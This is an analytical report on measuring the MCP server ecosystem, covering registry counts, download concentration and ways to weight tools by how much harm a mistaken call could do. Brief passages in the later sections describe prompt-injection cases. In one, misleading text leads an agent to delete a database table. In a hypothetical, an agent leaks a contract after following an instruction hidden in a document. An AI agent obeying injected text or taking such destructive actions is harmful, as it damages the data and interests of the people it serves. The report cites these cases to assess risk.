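Cleaning removes entries that should not count, but it can't add servers that every registry missed. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can be used to estimate how many servers are missing. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch carry marks. For servers, two registries can serve as the two catches.

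Take some invented round numbers. Registry A lists 10,000 servers, registry B lists 8,000, and 4,000 appear on both. B has therefore found 40% of the servers on A. If B found servers independently of A, it should also have found about 40% of all servers, which puts the total at 8,000 ÷ 0.4 = 20,000. In general,

*N* = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

where *a* and *b* are the sizes of the two lists and *m* is the number of servers on both. The two registries list 14,000 different servers between them, so the estimate implies that 6,000 more exist that neither lists.

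Suppose B copies 3,000 more entries from A. B grows to 11,000 and the overlap to 7,000, so the formula gives 10,000 × 11,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 15,700. The real total is still 20,000, and the registries still list 14,000 different servers, but the estimate of unseen servers has fallen from 6,000 to about 1,700. This happens because copying increases the overlap, which makes the registries' search look more thorough than it was. If B copied everything on A, the estimated total would fall to 14,000, with no unseen servers.

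The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry is designed for other catalogues to redistribute its entries. Some lists also require servers to be listed elsewhere first. For example, awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list, requires contributors to have their server listed on Glama before they submit it (Fiegel, 2026, *Merge branch 'main' into fix/remove-duplicates*). Every server that follows this rule appears on both lists, so we can learn almost nothing about the servers missing from both by comparing them.

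Differences in popularity also lower the estimate. A well-known server is likely to appear in every registry and an obscure one in none, which raises the overlap even if no registry copies another. Other errors raise the estimate. If two registries list the same server under different names and the researcher fails to match them, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too large. The same happens if registries specialise, for example by language.

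The overlap figures available for MCP are too uncertain for the calculation anyway. Guo and colleagues give the share of projects on more than one marketplace as 41.9% in one place and 32.3% in another. Neither figure fits their table, where valid projects average 2.4 listings each. Even if every project on two or three marketplaces were on three, and every project on four or more were on all six, the higher figure would give an average of only about 2.0. A marketplace may list the same project more than once, or the matching may have changed between calculations.

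A sounder approach would be to draw a random sample of servers from a source that doesn't depend on registries, such as a GitHub search for code that uses MCP's software libraries, and check what share of them the registries list. This would still cover only public code. No version of the method can count a company's internal servers, because they can't appear in either the sample or the registries.

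### The effect of AI-written servers

Writing an MCP server used to take a developer hours or days, and AI coding agents have cut much of that work. Stein looked for signs of these agents in each project's GitHub history. The signs included commits that named an AI agent as co-author, configuration files for AI coding tools, contributions from known AI accounts and commit messages that mentioned such tools. Stein counted a project as AI-assisted if at least one sign appeared in its first month. By this measure, the AI-assisted share of new servers rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

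Stein considers these figures underestimates, because a developer can paste in AI-written code without leaving a label. The method could also overstate AI's role, since a single configuration file doesn't show how much of the code an agent wrote. Part of the rise may reflect a change in labelling, as 69% of the AI-assisted servers carried traces of Claude, and tools that label their code are easier to detect. Labelling alone is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

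Server creation can also be fully automated. *Code2MCP* (2025) describes a system that generates a complete MCP service from a GitHub repository, given its address. GitHub has hundreds of millions of public repositories, so anyone with enough computing budget could publish huge numbers of servers that no user has asked for.

The number of servers becomes a weaker sign of demand when servers take less time to build. A developer who spends a weekend on a server presumably expects it to be worth that much work to someone, but one who spends ten minutes can expect far less benefit and still think it worthwhile. Suppose 600 ideas for servers are worth ten minutes' work, and 100 of those are worth a weekend's. If the time needed to build a server falls from a weekend to ten minutes, the number of servers rises from 100 to 600, although nobody wants any of them more than before. Someone who used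 the count to measure demand would report that demand had grown sixfold.

The number of tools is even easier to inflate than the number of servers. In Stein's data, AI-assisted servers had about 11.7 tools each, compared with 8.1 for the rest. Developers may use AI for more ambitious projects, but an agent can also add a tool for every function of a service with almost no extra effort, whether or not anyone needs it. As AI-assisted servers become more common, the number of tools will tend to grow faster than the number of servers.

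AI authorship is much weaker evidence of whether a server works. In Stein's data, downloads of AI-assisted servers followed a similar path to downloads overall, which would be surprising if most of those servers were useless. A server that took ten minutes to write can give an agent access to a new system just as a handwritten one can. So the lower cost of writing servers may increase what agents can actually reach, especially among small services whose owners would never have paid for an integration.

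Coding agents make duplicates harder to find. A developer who wanted another Gmail server in 2024 might have forked an existing one, leaving an obvious copy. A coding agent can write a new one with different names and structure, so comparing code may not reveal the duplication. Counting target systems avoids this problem because all Gmail servers count as one system.

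## How use is spread across listed integrations

A server can work and be the only one of its kind but still have no users. Package hosts, AI companies and server owners record different events, but their published figures all show that a few integrations account for most of the use, with the rest spread across thousands of others.

### What the usage measures record

A download is a request to a package host, such as npm or PyPI, for a copy of software. Stein describes a typical case in which a developer adds Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a web browser, to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. The host records one download whether the agent uses the server a thousand times or never. It records nothing if the machine already has a copy, if the developer runs the source code directly, or if the developer's company keeps a private mirror.

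Automation can push the download count far above the number of people involved. Many software teams rebuild their projects on a fresh machine every time someone changes the code, and each rebuild may download every package again. If one person adds a server to a project that is rebuilt this way 200 times a day, the project could download that server about 6,000 times a month.

Download counts also exclude remote servers and the connectors in AI products, because people use these without installing a package. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 verified servers to download figures, and warns that these figures may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what they rely on in routine work.

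"Install" has no standard definition. MCP.Directory's *Top 10 Most Popular MCP Servers in 2026* lists 414 installs for the Playwright server, while AgentRank's *The State of MCP Servers & Agent Tools in 2026* lists 1.77 million, a figure from the registry Glama. The smaller number probably covers only installs through MCP.Directory's own site.

A stricter count includes only copies that are still running, so unlike a cumulative total of listings, it falls when people stop using the software. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, receives reports from sites with its update checker turned on. Its *MCP Server Examples project page* shows seven sites using that module in the first week of August 2026, one in mid-September and 29 in mid-November.

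A count of active users records how many different people or accounts used an integration in a given period, so one busy user can't inflate it. A count of tool calls records every request to run a tool and comes closest to measuring exercised reach, but one user request can lead to several calls. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the example of preparing for a meeting, which takes calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. The number of calls can therefore increase because agents take more steps per user request, even if they reach no new systems.

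### A few packages with most of the downloads

The largest recent ranking is AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, which covers the 30 days to 5 December 2026. The site defines "installs" as downloads of the npm or PyPI package that a listing names. It has a figure for only 24,806 of its listings and treats use of the rest as unknown.

The measured listings had 99.1 million downloads, of which the top ten had 64.4 million, or 65%. The site's own figure for the top ten is 76.6% because it counts only downloads of the top 200 listings. The 24,606 measured listings below rank 200 averaged about 600 downloads each. Automated rebuilds and package scanners could easily produce that many without any agent using the server.

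The ranking is less reliable as a guide to which servers agents use. The packages in seventh and eighth place, "color-space" and "e2e", are generic components that software unrelated to MCP also installs. AWS MCP Server and Amazon ECS MCP Server have the same download count, 1,289,880, which suggests that both listings refer to one package and that the site counted its downloads twice. Browser Use and SeleniumBase, also in the top ten, are general browser-control libraries that developers can install without using MCP.

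Some real MCP servers near the top add nothing to an agent's reach. The Everything server, ranked ninth, is a reference server for testing MCP applications. Sequential Thinking, ranked fourteenth, helps a model organise its reasoning but doesn't connect to any outside system.

Stein's earlier data, from a different set of servers, show similar concentration. On npm, 13 servers accounted for 79.3% of downloads, and on PyPI, 13 accounted for 42.9%. Servers from registered companies such as PayPal, Google and GitHub accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads but only about 5% of the tools (8,469 of 177,436).

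The Social Science Research Council's *Read, Write, Act* (2025) used GitHub stars instead of downloads. Among 2,874 servers, the top ten had 45.7% of the stars and the top 10% had 88.3%. Stars are weaker evidence of use, as the study acknowledges, because a developer can star a project without running it. Browser Use had 61,000 stars, but many may have come from developers who wanted the library and not the MCP server.

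Use is also less varied than the list of published tools. Stein classed 18% of tools as serving business management, finance and customer service, but servers mainly for that work received 5% of downloads. Software and IT had 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. The gap in actual use is probably smaller, since office workers are more likely than developers to use connectors, which leave no download record.

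The size of the gap also depends on how researchers classify tools. Tang and colleagues found that 85% of tools serve fields other than software development, which seems to contradict Stein's 67% for software and IT. Stein's category includes work on IT systems of every kind, so a database tool could count as IT in Stein's study and as something else in Tang's. A comparison of published and used tools therefore needs to use the same categories for both.

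### The effective number of integrations

The share of the top ten says nothing about how evenly those ten divide their downloads. The effective number summarises the whole distribution as the number of equally used integrations that would show the same concentration:

*N*ₑ = 1 ÷ (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

where each *p* is one integration's share of total use. If four servers each have 25% of the use, the squares add up to 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the squares add up to 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9, although there are still four servers.

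For the 24,806 measured listings in AgentMarketIndex's ranking, the effective number is about 16. This is one divided by the sum of the listings' squared shares of downloads. The Storybook addon has the largest share, 15.2%, and adds 0.152², or 0.0231, to the sum. Firebase has 12.8% and adds 0.0164. The top 17 listings together add 0.0635. No lower listing can have a larger share than the seventeenth, so the rest can add at most 0.0011. The effective number is therefore between 15.5 and 15.7.

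Removing the irrelevant packages color-space and e2e lowers the effective number to about 14, because both were medium-sized and the leaders have larger shares without them. Counting the AWS package only once leaves the result at about 14. Leaving out Browser Use and SeleniumBase as well reduces it to about 12. It's unclear which packages belong in the ranking, but the choice barely changes the degree of concentration.

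The effective number barely changes when developers add listings that few people use. If they added 50,000 servers with ten downloads each, the number of listings would rise by 64%, but the effective number by only about 1%. The effective number is therefore hard to inflate by publishing more servers, but someone could still distort it by using an automated system to download one package millions of times.

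Stein's figures set an upper limit on the effective number for the earlier data. If 13 npm servers have 79.3% of downloads, the effective number is at most about 21, which it reaches when those 13 have equal shares. The same calculation gives a limit of about 70 for PyPI. Stein's servers differ from AgentMarketIndex's, so the lower figure for December 2026 doesn't show that use has become more concentrated.

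Economists judge competition in markets using the sum of squared shares, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) gives 0.25 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market, which corresponds to an effective number of four. The downloads have an effective number of 16, so they are not highly concentrated by that standard, and a market with 16 equal competitors would be fairly open. The number is low only compared with the tens of thousands of listings.

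Sohail applied the index to the networks that host remote servers and got 0.736, an effective number of 1.4 networks. Cloudflare's network carried 65 of the 76 servers that responded, so a single failure there could cut agents off from most of them. But 56 of the 76 came from Smithery, which hosts its servers on its own domain, so the result partly reflects how the sample was chosen.

### The missing record of calls

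The distribution of calls across servers would be better evidence than download counts because it would include remote servers and exclude rebuilds. Several organisations have part of this data, but none has published a distribution that covers many servers.

Smithery comes closest to showing how use is spread across listed integrations, because it gives each server a use count. Sohail used these counts to pick popular, middling and obscure servers for testing. Stein had Smithery's use totals for January to August 2025 but left them out of the trend analysis because they had no monthly breakdown. Stein's paper plots the distribution of Smithery uses but gives the top servers' shares only for npm and PyPI.

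Stein's 80% share for software and IT on Smithery is also uncertain. A table in the paper's appendix gives 65% and 75%, apparently because one figure counts each use of a server once and the other counts it once for every tool on the server. Scientific research and technical analysis gets 23% by the first method and 6% by the second, possibly because a few popular servers have very few tools. Downloads and uses therefore agree less closely than the main text suggests.

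PulseMCP estimated that local servers were downloaded 67 million times in April 2026, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*. Nordic APIs divides this by about 50 million developers worldwide to conclude that each downloads more than one server a month. That inference is unreliable because automated rebuilds could let a small minority of teams generate most of the downloads.

Companies that run AI applications can see calls to many servers, but only from their own users. GitHub's *Custom skills, agents, and MCP servers in usage metrics API* (2026) describes reports for organisations that use Copilot, its coding assistant. Since October 2026, these reports have named the MCP servers an organisation created itself, and each list can now hold 25 entries, up from five. GitHub evidently has the records to calculate an effective number across its customers, but each organisation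 sees only its own report.

Server owners see calls from many applications to one server. PostHog's *MCP leaderboard* reports this data for the company's product-analytics server, with separate views for calls and users. In one week, Claude Code had the largest share of any application, at 32.0%. Because the data covers only one integration, it doesn't show how agents divide their use among integrations.

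Benchmarks provide a small, artificial version of the missing distribution. *APEX-Harm* (2026), which tests whether agents stay safe in a simulated workplace, reports 8,700 calls to eight MCP servers in 180 runs with Google's Gemini 3.8. The code-execution server received 87.6% of the calls, so the effective number of servers was 1.3. Counting each server once per run in which it was used raises that number to 3.7, because agents often called code execution many times within a run. The runs took place under simulated attack and are not a sample of ordinary work, but they show how much the result depends on the unit counted. Distinguishing repeated steps from widespread use requires a distribution of users or tasks as well as one of calls.

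### Growth in use and growth in listings

Use has grown faster than the number of public tools, at least where both have a published series.

| What grew | Period | Growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools, running total (Stein) | January 2025 to February 2026 | 36-fold | 2.5 months |
| Monthly server downloads (Stein) | January 2025 to February 2026 | 175-fold | 1.7 months |
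| MCP calls by ChatGPT users (Agentic AI Foundation) | January to August 2026 | 98-fold | 1.1 months |
| Monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries (Soria Parra and Delimarsky) | November 2025 to November 2026 | About 8-fold | 4 months |

In Stein's data, monthly downloads rose from 0.08 million to 14 million while tools rose from about 4,900 to 177,000. Monthly downloads per public tool therefore rose from about 16 to about 79. This ratio is rough because the downloads cover a fifth of the servers, but the count of tools clearly understated the growth in downloads, by a factor of almost five.

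The comparison also sets a running total of tools against monthly downloads. If developers published 1,000 tools every month, the running total would rise from 1,000 to 14,000 over thirteen months, while a steady 1,000 downloads a month would show no growth. The method inflates the growth in tools relative to downloads, which makes the faster growth in downloads more striking.

The ChatGPT figure comes from the Agentic AI Foundation, which has an interest in MCP's success. Calls more than doubled in August alone. The foundation gives only a multiple, so calls could have risen from 10,000 to 980,000 or from 10 million to 980 million. Part of the growth came from OpenAI extending ChatGPT's MCP support to more people and more kinds of action during 2026.

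Use of individual services also grew rapidly. Calls to Resend, which sends email for software developers, doubled between July and August and passed a million a month. Railway, a hosting company, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500% over the same period. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that calls at Neon, a database company, have grown by about 14% a week since August, which would double them roughly every five weeks. The companies with the fastest growth have the most reason to publish it, so these cases don't show what happened to a typical server.

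Use can grow without spreading across more integrations. Suppose ten servers each have 10,000 downloads a month, and one then rises to 10 million while the others stay the same. Total downloads grow about a hundredfold, but the effective number falls from 10 to almost 1. Stein's growth series doesn't show whether growth was concentrated like this or spread over many servers, but calculating the effective number for each month from the underlying download records could.

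### Servers that an agent needs only once

A rarely used server can still be important. An agent may file a company's tax return only once a year, but that call may matter more than many searches of technical documentation. In the *APEX-Harm* runs, the calendar server received nine of the 8,700 calls, but four runs used it. If rare needs like these matter, a full count of servers could be a better guide to reach than any measure of use.

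The distribution of functions lends some support to this argument. Tang and colleagues found that 98.5% of tools have at least one alternative that does the same job, and that 74.1% have at least 20. Yet the other 1.5% or so are the only source of roughly 14,000 capabilities, almost a quarter of the 58,915 identified. A tool with no alternative can still be popular, but a measure that ignored all unpopular servers would probably miss many of these capabilities.

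A rarely used server is useful only if it works when the agent needs it. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 npm servers at random from a registry census and tried to start each one without repairing it. Only 48.8% completed the protocol's opening handshake, while 37.5% never started and 13.3% lacked credentials. In a hand-picked set of servers, 66.7% passed the same test. If the tools with no alternative fail as often as the randomly drawn servers, an agent can't use about half of those 14,000 capabilities. Supplying the missing credentials might raise the working share to about 62%, and a capable coding agent could repair some of the others.

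The agent also has to find the server. The descriptions of connected tools take up part of the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, found that six models had room for between 98 and 774 Alibaba Cloud tools. Their gateway instead searches the tools and gives the model a short list. It handled more than 3,000 tools, and the right one was among its top 15 suggestions 98% of the time.

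Search therefore makes rare tools much easier to find, at least within a managed collection. Alibaba had already connected these tools to its gateway and controlled which agents could use them. Tang and colleagues found 1.3 million public tools, more than 400 times as many, and an agent searching them would have to choose among many with similar functions and uncertain quality.

Most agents have no such gateway to the public registries. In a survey of nearly 100 technical leaders cited by Nordic APIs, most MCP users had between two and seven servers configured. A rare server that a user hasn't configured counts only toward the agent's available reach.

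The case for counting rarely used servers is therefore strongest when measuring available reach, but even then it supports counting distinct capabilities with at least one working server rather than every listing. Download figures can't identify which rarely used servers matter. A server with 600 downloads a month could be essential to one hospital, or all of its downloads could come from automated scanners.

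## Weighting integrations by what they let an agent do

Neither listings nor downloads record what a tool can do. A registry's total rises by the same amount whether developers publish a hundred weather servers or a hundred payment servers. Yet if an agent calls a weather server by mistake, the user gets an unneeded forecast, while a mistaken call to a payment server can send the user's money to a stranger.

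### Tools that read, reason or act

Stein sorted all 177,436 tools into three groups. Perception tools fetch information, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools work on information the agent already has, for example by running a calculation. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or the position of a drone. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each tool into one of eleven narrower categories within these groups, based on the tool's name, description and inputs and a summary of its server.

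To check the model's choices, Stein recruited 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning. Each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and they chose the same group as the model 81% of the time. They also agreed fairly well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

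By this classification, 51% of the public tools were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. But action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% in the 16 months to February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, accounted for most of the rise. Counting only listings would therefore understate how often developers download tools that act.

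The download shares measure tool use only indirectly. Package hosts count downloads of whole servers, so Stein credited each download to every tool on the server. If a server with 15 action tools and 5 perception tools were downloaded 100 times, it would contribute 1,500 action downloads and 500 perception downloads, even if no one used its action tools.

Classification errors are a smaller worry for the trend, because random errors would make the months look more alike and so are unlikely to have produced the rise. But a few servers have most of the downloads, so mislabeling one popular server could shift the share noticeably.

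### Stakes borrowed from occupations

The action group includes tools for submitting both feedback and cryptocurrency trades. The narrower categories don't separate these well either, since a tool that executes trades shares a category with calendar tools. Stein therefore added a measure of stakes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.

O*NET lists 18,796 tasks, too many for the model to process at once, so it matched each tool to a task in three steps. It chose one of 12 broad fields, then one of about 33 clusters within that field, then one of about 47 tasks within that cluster. A tool for checking investments, for instance, might be placed in business and finance, then in portfolio management, then under the task of evaluating investment risk. The tool is then given the stakes score of the occupation that does this task. The score comes from a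 survey of workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. It runs from 0 to 100, and Stein treats scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with far more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern would suggest. Stein also found a few high-stakes servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents. Across all occupations, a curve based on stakes explained only about 3% of the variation in the number of action tools, so that number is almost no guide to how much an occupation's decisions matter.

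The stakes scores are less reliable than the division into reading and acting. People agreed with the model's choice of broad field for 78% of servers and 74% of tools, but they agreed only modestly with one another on servers (a kappa of 0.32). Further down the hierarchy, even two AI models agreed less than 70% of the time, and the link to an occupation depends on this last, least reliable step.

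A tool correctly matched to an occupation can still get a misleading score. The occupation's score reflects all of a worker's decisions, while a tool usually supports one small part of the job. Surgeons score highly because they operate on people, but a tool that books their appointments would get the same score. Stein found this pattern in medicine, where tools processed images but did not authorise prescriptions. The score can also be too low. A tool that deletes a company's archive might get the modest score of a filing clerk.

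### Servers that can make payments

For payments, Stein asked the model directly what each server could do, which avoids the detour through occupations. The model used a five-point scale:

| Score | What the server can do with payments |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Show information, such as invoices or past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link, without executing it |
| 3 | Execute payments through a third party such as Stripe or PayPal |
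| 4 | Execute payments directly, for example on a blockchain |

One server that reads a user's bank balances and transactions scored 1. Another scored 4 because it held the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet and could send funds without outside approval. A catalogue sorted by subject would list both as finance servers.

Stein reports that the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The paper's chart caption describes them more loosely as servers with any payment tools, so the total may include some that only display invoices. Six people agreed with the model's payment scores 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

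The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold, from 47 to 1,578, while the number of public tools of all kinds rose 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because it compares servers with tools, but it suggests that payment servers' share of the catalogue stayed about the same. The absolute number still matters to a financial regulator because agents now have many more ways to lose money. Stein also found a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse than card payments.

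### The labels that developers attach

Since March 2025, MCP has let developers record this kind of information by attaching four labels to a tool. The labels show whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the world beyond a closed system. According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool without labels is assumed to be capable of destructive changes, and client applications must not trust the labels unless they trust the server, because nothing guarantees that the labels are accurate.

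Many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tools from the remote servers in the official registry that responded in July 2026, and 26% of the tools had no labels. But one publisher supplied 45% of the collection and gave each of its tools all four labels. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share was 47%. In Afsar's random sample of local servers, the unlabelled share was 59%, and each server had labelled either all of its tools or none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found no labels on 82% of 1,856 tools.

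Only 3.1% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census declared a destructive operation, and excluding the dominant publisher barely changed that figure. Stein's figure for action tools is far higher, at 36%. The gap is partly due to actions that destroy nothing, such as adding a calendar event. The rest is probably due to missing labels.

Someone has to read a tool's code to find out whether its labels are true. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, did this for a sample from 1,000 repositories in the official registry. They called a tool destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. About 5% of the destructive tools their software flagged were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. Including the tools the software missed raised this to at least 11%.

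Missing labels were much more common than false ones. An estimated 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step, with a margin of error from 43% to 88%. MCP's cautious default counts an unlabelled tool as destructive, so these tools are not mislabelled. But a weight based on labels would treat an unlabelled tool that reads the weather the same as one that deletes databases. Labels can help lower the weight of a trusted server's read-only tools, but they can't rank the other tools.

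Stein's classification depends on tool descriptions, which are another source of error. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools and found mismatches in 9.9%. For about a quarter of the mismatched tools, or roughly 2.5% of all tools, the main problem was an undeclared side effect, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. The most common mismatch was a description that overstated what the code could do, which would make a tool's weight too high.

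One tool that Shi and colleagues examined submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, the user would have to approve each order, but the code submitted orders straight away. Another tool was described as running database queries "safely", but it accepted any command and saved the result. Anyone weighting these tools from their descriptions would underestimate what both let an agent do.

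### Scopes and credentials

An agent can only do what its tools' credentials allow, however those tools are labeled. Scopes, the named permissions a user grants at login, would therefore be good evidence for weighting an integration if every server used them and requested only the ones it needed.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, the login system that issues tokens with scopes. Most of the 414 had either no authentication or a fixed token, and some used API keys. An outsider has no scopes to inspect on a server without OAuth.

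Where scopes exist, they can be too broad. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 ordinary web applications that log in to users' accounts. The education platform Canvas requested full access to Google Drive but only read files so that students could select them for assignments. A Slack add-on could see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Drive files, although it only needed to create files and change who could see them. *OAuthHub* attributes part of the problem to Google's scopes being too coarse for an application to request only what it needs. These applications are not MCP servers, but an MCP server that logs in to Google Drive has to choose from the same scopes.

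Databases provide the clearest evidence on MCP servers. *MAP* (Ma, Dai et al., 2026) examined 254 public servers that connect agents to databases. It compared the privileges specified in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code, and sorted both into reading, writing and administration. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class of privilege than the code appeared to need. Forty-seven servers were to be given full administrative rights, although 31 of those only read and inserted data. One server's instructions recommended an account with full privileges to read three tables of metadata.

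It isn't obvious whether to base a weight on the server's code or its credential. If the code can run only a few fixed queries, any privilege beyond what they need has no effect in ordinary use, though an attacker who took over the server could exploit it. If the server has a tool that runs any query the agent writes, the agent can do everything the credential allows. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a server that was intended only for reporting but held an administrator's credential. After misleading text entered the agent's context, the agent issued a command to delete a table of user records, and the database ran it. The best estimate for ordinary use is therefore what the code and the credential both permit, while the credential alone sets the upper limit if something goes wrong.

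Tools themselves can also have more access than they need. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of email summarisers that can also send or delete messages. It also describes permissions that accumulate because developers request more for new features but never give up those for withdrawn features. A weight assigned to a server when it was new would then be too low.

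Researchers have also tried to find powerful servers by scanning their code. Guo and colleagues found code that may invoke sensitive interfaces in 11.2% of valid servers, or about 900. Of these, 43% provided services related to authentication, but login code doesn't show what an agent can do once it has logged in. By Stein's broader test, 58% of verified servers had at least one action tool. The share of servers that deserve extra weight could therefore be about a tenth or more than half, depending on the definition.

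Scanning for overly broad access is harder still. Kraishan checked 42 such findings from a scanner by hand, and only ten (24%) were correct. The scanner could detect a broad scope in the code but not whether the server used or enforced it.

### The risk of real calls

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined what agents did, whereas all the evidence above concerns what they could do. It used 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, and Claude judged each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The true level of human involvement is probably lower, since Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when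 none was.

Irreversible actions can make up only 0.8% of calls even though action tools have 65% of downloads, because many actions can be undone. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore the old version of an edited file. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits 500 files contributes 500 calls, while an agent that sends one contract contributes one, so the share of agents that do something irreversible could be much higher than 0.8%. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover only one company's models.

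Anthropic also had Claude score each call's risk from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, trading cryptocurrency 2.2 and sending meeting reminders 1.7. Anthropic treats these scores as comparisons between actions rather than precise measurements, and it could not tell whether the trades were real. The high score for medical records is still a good reason not to give every reading tool a low weight. A tool that only reads records can cause irreversible harm if it discloses a diagnosis to the wrong person.

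### A weight for three integrations

Stein suggests that future work should distinguish actions by their duration, reversibility and consequences. A simple weight could estimate the lasting loss from one mistaken call:

*w* = *s* × *a* × *u* × *p*

The scale of the effect, *s*, is the loss if the agent had full control of whatever the call touches. The access factor *a* is 1 for a tool that can write and less for one that only reads. The share of the loss that nobody can undo is *u*, and *p* is the chance that a mistaken call gets past human approval. The values below are invented to show how the calculation works.

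| Integration | Scale, *s* | Access, *a* | Cannot be undone, *u* | Gets past approval, *p* | Weight, *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather reader | $100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Calendar server that edits events | $200 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Payment server with a $5,000 limit | $5,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2,250 |

The weather reader gets a low value for access because a wrong forecast might spoil a $100 trip, but only if someone acts on it. An agent using the calendar server can make someone miss a meeting by moving the event, though people can usually move it back before the meeting starts. An agent using the payment server can lose thousands of dollars, and the bank will recover little of it. Under these weights, the payment server counts as much as 225 weather readers, rather than the same as one, as it would in a plain count.

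The formula can also rank reading above writing. Suppose a server reads medical records whose disclosure would cost $50,000, and it has the same access value as the weather reader and the same approval step as the payment server. Its weight is 50,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 2,500, slightly more than the payment server's.

Reversibility depends on how a tool is used and how other people respond. The same tool might move a file to a recycling bin or delete it permanently, and the move is easier to undo. Trofimov and Novikov describe a company that withdraws an offer after a supplier has already acted on it, which doesn't undo what the supplier did. A value for *u* should therefore reflect what usually happens after a call, including other people's reactions, and not just whether the tool has an undo function.

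Human approval depends even less on the listing. If a user stops approving each payment and lets payments run automatically, *p* rises from 0.5 to 1 and the weight doubles to 4,500, even though the server hasn't changed. For a public registry, the safest assumption is that calls will run without human approval. Yao and colleagues estimated that 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server, and 32 of the 41 open-source applications and developer kits they examined didn't ask for approval by default. Claude, which does ask by default, was not among the 41. A company that knows its own agents require approval can use a lower value of *p*.

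The weights are better for ranking integrations than for adding them up. In a registry with 1,000 weather readers and ten payment servers like those in the table, the payment servers make up 1% of the integrations but 69% of the total weight. If the true loss from a bad payment is twice the estimate, correcting it raises the total by 69% but leaves the ranking the same. Anyone publishing a weighted total should show how it changes under different assumptions, or report how many integrations fall in each broad band of weight.

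### Why weights do not simply add up

Even perfect weights for single tools would give the wrong total for an agent that has several. For example, one tool might read a user's confidential contracts and another might send messages. An agent with only the first can show the contracts to the user, who is entitled to see them, and an agent with only the second can send an embarrassing message but has no contracts to reveal. An agent with both can send a contract to a competitor, perhaps because it misunderstood a request or followed an instruction hidden in a document.

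Suppose the reading tool has a weight of 20 on its own and the messaging tool 50. If leaking a contract would cost $50,000, nobody could undo the leak and approval would stop half of such mistakes, the combination adds 25,000. The weight of the pair is then 25,070 instead of 70. For a larger set of tools, the total is

*W* = sum of all *w*ᵢ + sum of all *c*ᵢⱼ

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the extra weight from having tools *i* and *j* together. This term can also be negative. A second tool for sending the same emails from the same account adds almost nothing to what the agent can do, so most of its weight should cancel out.

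*MCP-38* similarly notes that attackers gain the combined powers of all the tools an agent has loaded. In terms of operations, an agent's reach is the union of what its tools can do. The possible harm can exceed the total from each tool used alone, because one tool's output can become another's input. Zha and colleagues concluded from their study of 90,200 tools that researchers need to examine chains of tools as well as individual ones.

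Two tools with write access can also cause problems in combination. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking fits the budget, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. A person asked to approve each booking separately might have accepted both, so approving calls one at a time protects less against harmful combinations than against obvious mistakes.

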